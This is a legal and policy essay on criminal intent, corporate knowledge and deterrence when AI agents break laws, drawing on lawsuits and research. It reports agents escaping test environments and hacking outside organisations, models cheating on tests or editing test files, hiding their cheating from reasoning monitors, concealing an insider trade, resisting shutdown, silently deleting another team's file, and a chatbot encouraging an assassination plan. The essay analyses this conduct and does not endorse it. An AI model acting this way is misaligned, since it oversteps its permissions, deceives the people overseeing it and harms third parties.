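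Ayres and Balkin argue that the usual reason for protecting honest mistakes in defamation law does not apply to software, which has no liberty to lose and cannot be frightened into silence. But its designers can be frightened, and a company worried about lawsuits might stop its model from discussing any politician's criminal record, even accurately. Ayres and Balkin reply that defamation law does not normally excuse a speaker because listeners wanted to hear the speech. This does not fully answer the objection, because they would also make it easier to hold the company liable than to hold a newspaper liable for the same false statement about a public figure.

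Objective standards are easier to defend when the result is compensation or an order to change a practice than when it is a conviction. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network because its developer tested it poorly, the developer is at fault for the poor testing, which is a different fault from hacking.

Under the legal fiction that Mukherjee and Chang propose, a court would still ask whether a human was at fault. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The request is lawful and doesn't suggest that the user knew about the copying, so the court would look for signs of human fault in CreatorBot's goals, predictions and safeguards.

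This method should work well for showing carelessness. If a system could predict that a source was off limits but had no safeguard to make it stop, someone probably left the safeguard out or never tested for the problem. The method gives weaker evidence of what anyone intended. Developers train models by rewarding results, and a model may learn to get them in a way its developers never imagined and would have forbidden. A system that pursues a goal relentlessly may show only that its developers rewarded success without thinking hard enough about the means.

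*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI agents that hire people online to carry out parts of a crime. Under criminal law, someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime is guilty of it. If an adult sends a small child to take a wallet, the adult is the thief. But suppose a user asks an agent for something lawful, and the agent hires a courier to deliver stolen goods. Neither the user nor the courier knows that the goods are stolen, and Krook argues that the agent cannot have criminal intent. On that view, the rule makes no one guilty, because it assumes that a guilty person is directing the innocent one.

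Krook would fill this gap with new duties for humans. Users and hired workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, without proof of a guilty mind (*mens rea*). This could make a courier a criminal for failing to suspect an ordinary-looking parcel. Krook would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards, which is much easier to reconcile with the reasons for requiring *mens rea* because the person chooses to bypass them.

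### Agents outside their test environments

These questions arose in a real case in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI claims it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it days later.

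Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered the systems of outside organisations. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that the models were taking part in an exercise to find information hidden on a network. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the tests. Anthropic says that in most cases the models did what the test asked while holding "a false belief about whether the environment was real". Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that Meta and Google have made similar disclosures.

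Hacking laws generally require knowledge or intention. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon invoked against Perplexity, covers intentional access without authorisation. Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only if a person intends to access a program or data and knows that the access is unauthorised. These requirements protect someone who opens the wrong file by accident, or a security tester whose client gave the wrong address.

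A human tester given Anthropic's instructions would have had a good defence at first, because they had been told that every system within reach was part of the exercise. That defence would weaken once the tester saw evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic reports that older models continued after finding such evidence, while the newest model involved stopped. If a court judged the agents by the standards it applies to humans, the older models would have a weaker defence than the newest, although Anthropic's staff had made the same mistake about internet access in every case.

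Prosecutors would have to show a guilty mind in a person or a company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker there was no sign that the companies had instructed their agents to enter other networks, and that an agent's own intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thought the Justice Department had laws it could use against a company that had tested its agents recklessly. Recklessness would fit more naturally than intention, because a company can consciously ignore the risk of a break-in without wanting one.

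### The agents' own words

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit organisation, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September over the Hugging Face incident. LASST claims that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

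LASST relies partly on what the agents wrote to show what they knew. Many AI models produce text as they work through a problem, before they act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint cites evidence that some agents recognised in their reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", and that another called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". Similar sentences in a human suspect's notebook would help a prosecutor prove knowledge.

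Much of this evidence comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. An outside investigation is more convincing than a company's own account, but six days is a short time to examine an incident involving hundreds of agents. A sentence written by one agent is also weak evidence of what the others had registered.

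Experiments give reason to doubt that such text always shows what drove a model's choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer hidden in the prompt. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When the prompt presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access, Claude disclosed using it 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent.

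Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of its intentions. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a model at OpenAI that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote openly that it was going to. When the researchers penalised it for writing this, it learned to leave it out and went on cheating. If courts treated written reasoning as a confession, companies would have a reason to train their models to write less incriminating text, which would make misconduct harder to detect.

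The evidence is better when a task is too hard for the model to complete without writing down its steps. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models struggled to hide their aims on such tasks. A break-in lasting days and involving many agents is closer to such a task than to a multiple-choice question, because the agents had to plan and share information. The experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

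The research mainly weakens innocent-looking text as evidence. A model that usually fails to mention a hint can also fail to mention its reason for entering a system, so a record with nothing incriminating in it proves little. An incriminating sentence is stronger evidence. If an agent wrote that it was outside its authorised task, that information was almost certainly available to it when it acted, which is close to what the law means by knowledge. The sentence does not establish why the agent continued, and models trained on human writing may sometimes produce a hacker's phrases that have little connection to what they do next.

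Investigators could test whether an agent knew its target was real in the same way as they could test a model's stated reasons for refusing a taxpayer, by changing the facts and running it again. They would give it clear evidence that the target was real in one run and simulated in the other. If the agent stops only when the target is real, it is responding to the difference. If it continues in both runs, it may still have registered the difference without changing its choice. In a human, that would usually count as knowledge in law, as with a burglar who knows a house is occupied but doesn't care.

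Yao rejects any attempt to look inside the model for a decision to cause harm, because the science of interpreting models isn't yet reliable enough for a trial. Under this approach, a court would still consider an agent's written reasoning, but as part of the record of where the agent departed from its task. Using the text this way is safer and may be enough for many civil claims.

### From the agent's knowledge to the company's

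Proving what the agents knew would not prove that OpenAI knew it. LASST cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. The section bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not obviously attribute an agent's knowledge to OpenAI. According to the complaint, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, California's hacking law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes one to be accessed. OpenAI could therefore still deny that it had the knowledge the hacking law requires.

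The older cases about companies would direct a court to different evidence. The answers below are estimates, since no court has decided these points.

| Approach | Anthropic's incidents | OpenAI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| A directing mind, as in *Tesco* | Anthropic has disclosed nothing to suggest that a senior person knew | A senior person would have to have known of the access or deliberately avoided finding out |
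| Collective knowledge, as in *Bank of New England* | Anthropic and Irregular may each have had part of the picture, but the case added up knowledge within one company | Warnings that reached different employees might add up to knowledge, but not to an intention |
| The purpose of the rule, as in *Meridian* | The agents' information might count, though at first it was wrong | The agents' information might count, which would help LASST most |
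| An objective standard | Should someone have checked whether the internet was available? | Was it reasonable to run these tests with the safeguards and monitoring in place? |

The *Meridian* approach leads to an awkward choice between two purposes of hacking laws. These laws protect computer owners, and Hugging Face was no better off because the intruders were software. Counting the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's would serve that purpose. But the word "knowingly" is meant to spare people who did not realise what was happening, which may describe everyone at the company. LASST wants an injunction and no damages, so counting the agents' knowledge would do OpenAI limited harm in this case. However, the same section also creates crimes, and prosecutors could later rely on the same reading. The judges in Amazon's case similarly worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability.

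LASST's better argument is therefore about what people at OpenAI knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the claim that the company knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, before the attack on Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. If so, someone at the company knew something had gone wrong. It would still matter whether that person knew agents could reach outside systems, or only that they had misused an internal one. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

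Automated monitoring could make such knowledge rarer. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports METR's testimony to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. A monitor might record a serious warning that no employee reads. A court that counted only human knowledge would then treat the company as ignorant, while a company that paid people to read the warnings would face a greater risk of liability. An objective standard removes this incentive to leave warnings unread, because a reasonable company would make sure that serious ones reached someone who could act on them.

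Later lawsuits have moved in that direction. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a separate suit against OpenAI on 16 November under the same law and a provision for stopping public nuisances. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question (Kovacs, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, 2026).

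The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing its models without adequate safeguards, but also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", an objective claim about what the company should have expected. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it "ignored or missed" signs of their escape in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring the signs would be at least reckless, while missing them may only be negligent. The state could win either way under an objective standard, but a prosecutor who had to prove knowledge would need to show that someone at OpenAI saw the signs and understood them.

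## Rules that work through fear of punishment

Legislators attach penalties to rules partly to deter people from breaking them. Suppose a haulage firm can save £200 by skipping a brake inspection, and officers catch one in ten of the firms that do this. A £500 fine then costs the firm an average of £50 per skipped inspection, so a firm that cares only about money will skip them all. Obeying the rule becomes cheaper only when the fine exceeds £2,000.

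Economists say a penalty deters when *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of being caught, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule.

The formula treats a one-in-ten chance of losing £2,000 as equal to a certain loss of £200, but most people don't. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) cites research finding that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Romilly's argument against unenforced death sentences relied on the same idea.

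The condition also takes four things for granted about whoever faces the penalty:

- They count the penalty as a loss.
- They know about it and have some idea how likely it is.
- They will still exist, with something left to lose, when the penalty arrives.
- They can change their conduct in response.

A human driver who speeds usually meets all four requirements, but an AI agent that the law deems to be the driver may meet none. It has no money, and its instructions may not mention the fine. The copy that was speeding may have stopped running before the case reaches court, and if the software is unchanged, the next copy will drive the same way. Companies raise some of the same problems.

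### A fine larger than the company

*No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981), a study of how to punish companies, takes its title from an old complaint that they have no soul to damn and no body to kick. One obstacle to deterring a company is that it may own very little.

If a company can gain £10 million by breaking a rule and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the fine must exceed £100 million to deter it, or £90 million if it also has to hand back the gain. But a company worth £50 million can't lose more than that, however large the fine, so its expected penalty is only about £5 million and breaking the rule still pays. The regulator could instead try to catch more offenders, but it would have to catch more than one in five to deter this company.

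The people who decide for the company may have even less to fear. A manager might earn a large bonus from the scheme this year and work elsewhere by the time the company is fined, in which case only the company pays.

*No Soul to Damn* accepts that companies are hard to deter for several reasons, but argues that the law must still punish the firm as well as the individual who made the decision. It also considers punishing firms through adverse publicity or an "equity fine", which a company pays in new shares instead of cash. An equity fine helps when a company is worth much more than the cash it holds. If the company in the example had only £10 million in the bank, a court could take at most that much in cash. An equity fine would raise the limit to nearly £50 million, which would still be too little.

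Prison avoids the problem because poor managers dislike it as much as rich ones do, but a court can imprison only a guilty individual.

### Sentencing a company to prison

In *Velliappa Textiles* (2003), India's Supreme Court considered the prosecution of a private company under sections of the Income Tax Act that required both imprisonment and a fine. The majority reasoned that a company cannot be imprisoned and that a court may not impose only part of a mandatory sentence, so it held that a company could not be prosecuted for such an offence.

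The question soon returned in *Standard Chartered Bank v Directorate of Enforcement*, which concerned foreign exchange offences that also carried mandatory imprisonment. The bank relied on *Velliappa*, but the judges who first heard the argument doubted that decision and referred the question to a larger bench. On 5 May 2005 the Supreme Court of India (2005) overruled *Velliappa* by three votes to two and held that a court could prosecute a company and impose the fine alone.

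The majority's result fits the statute's purpose better. Under the foreign exchange law, imprisonment was mandatory only when the offence involved more than 100,000 rupees. On the *Velliappa* reading, a bank could be prosecuted for a small offence but not for a large one, which Parliament is unlikely to have wanted. The dissenters' objection was also reasonable, because judges normally read criminal statutes strictly and leave it to the legislature to change the punishment.

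The solution worked because a bank has money, so it would still want to avoid the fine after the judges removed the prison term. If a legislature deemed an AI agent to be the offender, a court could remove the prison term in the same way, but the agent could not pay the fine either. The rule would still forbid the conduct, but the court would have no penalty to impose.

### Deterrence without fear

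One response is that AI agents cannot usefully be treated as offenders. Krook considers holding them responsible for crimes and finds the idea unsatisfying in practice. Other scholars, including Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor in 2024, have argued for deterring AI systems themselves.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) develops this argument in detail. It argues that deterrence requires a goal but not a feeling, since even *E. coli* bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins. An agent trying to finish a task already changes its plan when a tool is missing or a method is too slow. If a court will confiscate money or computing power that the agent needs for the task when it breaks the law, a competent agent will choose a lawful plan instead.

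They also explain why punishing humans would not be enough. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse for the law to punish only Wal-Mart. The company often can't predict or prevent such an act, while the employee can prevent it by not committing it. In their view, people who use AI agents will often be in Wal-Mart's position, because watching every step would cost more than the agent saves.

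The comparison with Wal-Mart's employee is weaker than it looks because the employee, unlike software, has a life outside the company and can go to prison. A company that cannot supervise an agent can still decide not to use it. If the company had to pay for all the harm its agents caused, it would have a reason to make that decision carefully, even though it could not prevent each harmful act.

### Which agent to punish

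A penalty also has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve slow home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and recruit cheaper ones. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these agents connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that approved the connection.

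Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity links an agent's action to a human who might be responsible. "Thick" identity separates agents from one another by their goals, so that a penalty for one agent's conduct sets back the goals that led to it.

Their example of the second problem is identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But suppose each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to everything and give her property to Betty, so only punishing both will deter them. The law must treat the twins as two people in the first case and as one in the second.

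The same difficulty would arise with the property company's 1,000 copies. If they all shared the goal of getting the tenant to leave, deleting the copy that sent the worst message would be almost no loss to them. But if each copy worked for a different landlord, deleting all of them would punish 999 for a message they had not sent. Counting the human instructions, as suggested earlier, shows whom to sue but not what the agents would treat as a loss.

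### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal fiction to solve both problems, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". It would work like this:

1. Identifiable humans own the A-corp, which can hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name.
2. The owners give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager.
3. The A-corp acts, in the eyes of the law, only when an action carries its certificate. The manager can give other AIs limited permission to use it.
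4. If the A-corp causes harm, a court can take its money and computing power. The owners may also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The certificate provides thin identity by identifying the A-corp's owners. Thick identity is meant to develop over time. An AI manager that needs the A-corp's resources has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might waste the resources or break the law and leave the A-corp to pay. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving ones to behave like single agents with consistent goals, so fines can influence their behavior.

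This fiction is more useful than deeming an agent to be an offender, because it creates an entity that owns property and lasts long enough to lose it, rather than assuming that software already has something to lose. It could therefore meet the third of the four requirements and perhaps the first.

But an A-corp could have the same problem as the company worth £50 million. If it holds £1 million and can gain £10 million, even taking everything it has will not deter it, whatever the chance of detection. An owner could also set up hundreds of A-corps with very little money in each. Requiring a minimum amount of capital or insurance would help, but somebody would have to estimate in advance how much harm an A-corp might do.

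An agent's goal may also be too short-lived for a fine to deter it. An agent that must get concert tickets by Friday has no use for money on Saturday, so a fine next year would not interfere with its goal. An AI manager with a long-term goal could restrain the agent, but only if the manager was watching. Natural selection among A-corps is also a slow remedy, because the careless ones disappear only after they have harmed someone, and some of the survivors may just be good at hiding what they do.

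An agent can reduce its chance of being caught instead of obeying the rule. If an A-corp that stands to gain £10 million can lower that chance from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the fine needed to meet the deterrence condition rises from £100 million to £1 billion. OpenAI's experiment, in which a model stopped writing about its cheating but kept cheating, suggests that penalties can teach software to hide its offences, as humans do.

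According to Arbel and colleagues, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses because such businesses would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues also list "treacherous turns" among the objections to their proposal, meaning that an AI might obey while it is weak and stop once it is strong enough to resist. A-corps make this worry more serious because they deter an AI by letting it accumulate resources that could make it hard to punish.

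### Telling a model about a fine

Experiments can test part of the argument by checking whether current models behave differently when told about a penalty or an inspection. An early study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 trade shares. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) describes how the model made an illegal insider trade when its manager pressured it to perform, and then hid the reason. Strong instructions against this reduced the deception but did not eliminate it. Newer experiments cover many more models.

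Okamoto and colleagues varied both the fine and the chance of an audit. They gave twelve models the role of a purchasing assistant choosing a supplier of printer toner. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200. An uncertified supplier offered better toner and faster delivery for $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

| What the model was told | Fine | Chance of an audit needed to make obeying cheaper | Gemini 3 Flash's compliance |
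|---|---|---|---|
| The rule only | None mentioned | Not applicable | 100% |
| An audit is "unlikely" | $2,400 | No chance is high enough | 34% |
| An audit is "likely" | $7,200 | More than one in three | 100% |

The last two rows are close to what the deterrence condition predicts, but the first is not. With no fine mentioned, a model that only compared costs would have chosen the cheap supplier. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with a study of daycare centres in which a fine for late collection made more parents late, because they treated it as a price. A simpler possibility is that the assistant, which the company had told to save money, took the small fine and unlikely audit as a hint that the rule did not matter much.

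The other models varied widely. Under the small fine, five of the twelve still complied every time, while Gemma 4's compliance rate fell from 100 to 48 per cent. Each figure comes from at most 25 attempts, so small differences mean little, but falls this large are hard to explain by chance.

The fine in this experiment would have fallen on the company, so a model that responded to it was taking the company's interests into account. The results are therefore better evidence about whether penalties on companies can influence their agents' choices than about whether a model is averse to being punished. For models like Gemini 3 Flash, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the fine out of the instructions. The usual advice about deterrence is the opposite, because deterrence depends on people knowing the penalty.

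Other pressures could affect compliance more than the fine. When the rule was worded as information and the fine was small, mentioning an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9 per cent or less. If a legislature tripled the fine, it would do little to offset the pressure from an employee who writes that the toner must arrive tomorrow.

### Telling a model that someone is watching

Ozer and Nti varied the stated risk of detection instead of the penalty. They gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the program had to recognise palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". A model could pass every test only by departing from the specification or editing the test file, and the researchers counted either as cheating.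 In half the attempts, the instructions added that a human auditor would review every change.

In the main sample of five models, the warning had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests. In a further analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, the models differed:

| Model | Cheated without the warning | Cheated with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
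| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Two Claude models | 0% | 0% |

The models' statements about punishment were a poor guide to how they responded to it. In a separate part of the study, Ozer and Nti asked models to imagine having human impulses and then offered them a shortcut at work. When DeepSeek and Qwen refused, they sometimes gave the risk of being caught or of damaging their own standing as the main reason. GPT-5.6 never did, and usually gave moral reasons. Yet GPT-5.6 was the one that cheated less when told about an auditor.

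A threat of shutdown did not change how much the models cheated, but the study used the threat to pressure them to complete the task, not to punish cheating. If anything, the threat gave them a reason to cheat.

The most effective change was to tell the models, without any threat, that the specification took priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. With those instructions, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. The original instructions had told the models to follow the specification but also said the work would be accepted only if every test passed. Much of the cheating may therefore have come from uncertainty about which instruction mattered more, which a larger penalty would not have removed.

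### Threatening failure

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a penalty on the model's own task. They gave 22 models 23 computer security puzzles, in which a model has to break into a practice system to find hidden text. Models could cheat by searching the web for published solutions or by reading the answer from the files that ran the test. With no rule against this, they tried to cheat in 33.0 per cent of attempts. This fell to 18.6 per cent when they were told to solve the puzzles legitimately, and to 8.5 per cent when they were warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

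The warning also told the models that the test was monitored and gave a longer list of forbidden acts. Either addition could have helped, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The effect also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.2 per cent to zero, while Grok 4.20's fell only from 52.2 to 43.5 per cent.

The warning forbade cheating by searching the web for answers or by looking through the test's own files. Cases of web searching fell from 161 to 25, but cases of looking through the files rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not looked through the files before began to do so.

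Punishing one actor can also influence others who learn of it. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8 to 92 per cent. But Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that catching one agent's cheating does not always discourage others. In one result from 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, 34 per cent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat they could see.

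One likely reason for the difference is that Grok was told only about the fine, while Vaid's agents could see how the cheat worked. A rejected piece of work is also a much milder penalty than a fine. Still, a court publishing a case to deter other agents might do better to publicise the punishment and withhold the method.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes something closer to an A-corp, because its AI sellers lose reputation, and therefore sales, when buyers complain. The marketplace ignores a small number of complaints, since some will be mistaken. The researchers told a seller to exploit this by lying as often as it could without incurring the penalty. It miscalculated and lied between 47 and 77 per cent of the time, which ruined its reputation. A penalty that grew with each excess complaint limited the seller much better than one that applied only after complaints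 crossed a threshold. The paper calls this deterrence, but the seller kept lying. The penalty seems to have protected buyers mainly by sending fewer of them to that seller.

### Differences between models

Models cheat often enough that researchers can compare them without any threat of punishment. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do.

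In December, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

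Gray Swan did not vary fines or legal risk, so its figures cannot show whether penalties deter models. They do show that the rate of cheating depends heavily on which model a company uses. Even two Google models, subject to the same laws, differed almost eightfold, with the newer Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0 per cent of runs. Such differences must come largely from how companies build and train their models.

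*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) allows a more direct comparison between the model and its circumstances. Its researchers placed agents in teams where a colleague stayed silent, encouraged honesty or encouraged cheating. The colleague's attitude changed the average rate of cheating by about ten percentage points, from 55.7 to 66.2 per cent. Two Claude models never cheated in any of the teams, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did. (GPT-5.6 never read the colleague's message, so the message could not have influenced it.)

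A legislature that set one fine for all AI agents would therefore be setting it for very different systems. Some would rarely break the rule even without a fine, others might not respond to one, and a model's response could change with its next software update. People vary too, but most have at least some fear of prison, and legislators have long experience of how people respond to it.

### Shutdown, retraining and the other purposes of punishment

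Deterrence is only one reason to punish. Another is incapacitation, which stops an offender from offending again, as prison does while it lasts. Courts cannot imprison an AI agent, but they could order a company to shut it down or retrain it. Punishment can also serve as retribution, giving wrongdoers what they deserve, and as public condemnation of the act.

| Purpose | Shutting the agent down | Retraining the agent |
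|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Possible if shutdown would set back its goals and it can take that into account before acting | Unlikely, though retraining may improve its conduct in another way |
| Incapacitation | Effective if every relevant copy stops | Effective if the change lasts outside tests |
| Retribution | Only if the agent can deserve punishment and be harmed by it | The same, and the retrained agent may not be the one that did wrong |
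| Public condemnation | Possible, but a public judgment could do this without a shutdown | Weak, because it looks like a repair |

Incapacitation is the most promising of these, because it does not depend on what the agent wants. It is also where modern software differs most from the deodand, since forfeiting a cart did nothing about other carts, while a company can withdraw a faulty model everywhere at once. Withdrawal may not work if the model's files are already public, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it.

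Deterrence also depends on what counts as the agent. Arbel and colleagues point out that if all copies of a model share one goal, ending a single conversation is a small loss because the others can continue, whereas it could be a serious loss if each conversation has its own goal. Threatening an agent with shutdown may also backfire, because it could prevent anyone from switching it off instead of obeying the law. In the blackmail experiments mentioned earlier, some models were trying to avoid being shut down.

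Retraining is closer to rehabilitation than to punishment. Developers do use penalties in training, adjusting a model to make it less likely to repeat an output that scored badly. But this changes the model directly, without requiring it to foresee or fear punishment. Retraining can therefore work on a model that no fine would deter, provided that the model hasn't merely learned to behave well during tests. *No Soul to Damn* similarly asks whether a company that a court places on probation can be rehabilitated, and what the court should require of it. A court could put a retrained agent on a kind of probation by limiting it to low-risk tasks until inspectors had checked its conduct in real use.

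Retribution is much harder to justify. Nobody has established that current AI agents can suffer or deserve blame, and if they can't, switching one off gives a victim only the appearance of justice. If they can suffer, a court would have to decide whether it is fair to delete thousands of copies for what one of them did.

Krook describes a British case that shows how these purposes diverge. Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the app Replika, that he planned to kill the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." The authorities later arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

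Deleting Sarai would have stopped that companion from encouraging Chail again, but other companions on the same app could still have encouraged someone else. Retraining the model behind them might have prevented that. If a human friend had given the same encouragement, a court that convicted the friend would also have told the friend, and everyone else, that it was wrong. A court could publicly say the same about Sarai's words, but this would matter only to the people who build and use such companions.

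## Making a company answer for what the AI did

A penalty that has no effect on software may still affect the people who own or build it. So a legislature that deems an automated driving system (ADS) to be the driver must also decide who gets the ticket for a traffic violation.

Under Utah Code's *Licensing* (2025), "the ADS is the operator" whenever the automated driving system (ADS) is driving. The system needs no licence, must "satisfy electronically" every physical act the law requires of a human driver, and is responsible for obeying traffic laws. The section that creates this fiction does not specify who pays if the system disobeys them. Utah also forbids its public bodies to recognise AI as a legal person, so the system cannot own money to pay a fine.

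Insurance addresses part of the problem. According to *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a table from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, Utah requires the same liability cover for automated vehicles as for ordinary ones, while California requires at least $5 million. But insurers compensate people who have been hurt, and do not normally pay a fine for running a red light when nobody was hurt. Traffic fines exist to change how people drive before they hurt someone.

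Texas law specifies who answers for a self-driving vehicle's traffic violations. It used to treat the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, solely for judging whether the vehicle had obeyed traffic laws. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, made the system itself the operator, but sends any citation to the vehicle's owner or to the company that holds a state authorization to run it. According to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, only commercial operators need an authorization. The owner of a private self-driving car would therefore get the ticket for an illegal turn even if she was asleep in the back, though she can't change the software that made the turn.

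The same Texas law shows why it helps to name a human as well. After a collision, "the automated motor vehicle", a person acting on its behalf or any human driver must carry out the usual duties, which include helping the injured. Although a car can call an ambulance, it cannot give first aid, and because the law mentions a person acting for the vehicle, a company can at least send someone to do so.

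### A U-turn in San Bruno

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn and found nobody in the driver's seat. Mixon recounts a sergeant's explanation that officers can leave a parking ticket on a windscreen, but a ticket for a moving violation has to go to a driver.

Waymo does get fined when its cars park illegally. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that its cars received 4,178 tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026. The fines total nearly $1 million, or about $120 per ticket. The faster pace in 2026 may only reflect more cars and more trips, but the fines have not stopped Waymo's cars from parking illegally.

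Since 1 July 2026, California police have had a different way to deal with moving violations. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, sets out most of the procedure:

1. An officer sees an apparent traffic violation and confirms that the automated system was engaged.
2. The officer writes a notice to the manufacturer and leaves it with the vehicle's registration papers, or gives it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company.
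3. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it as urgent because the driving seemed to endanger someone.
4. The DMV reviews the incident and can ask for video and for data on speed, braking and steering.
5. The DMV decides what the manufacturer must correct, and can limit or withdraw its permit if the driving poses an unreasonable risk. Missing the deadline in step 3 can also cost the company its permit.

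The notice carries no fine. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman quoted by the Miami Herald, said it goes to the manufacturer because the manufacturer is "responsible for correcting the behavior". This is sensible, because a fine of a few hundred dollars would have little effect on Waymo, while an order to change its software could prevent many more illegal turns.

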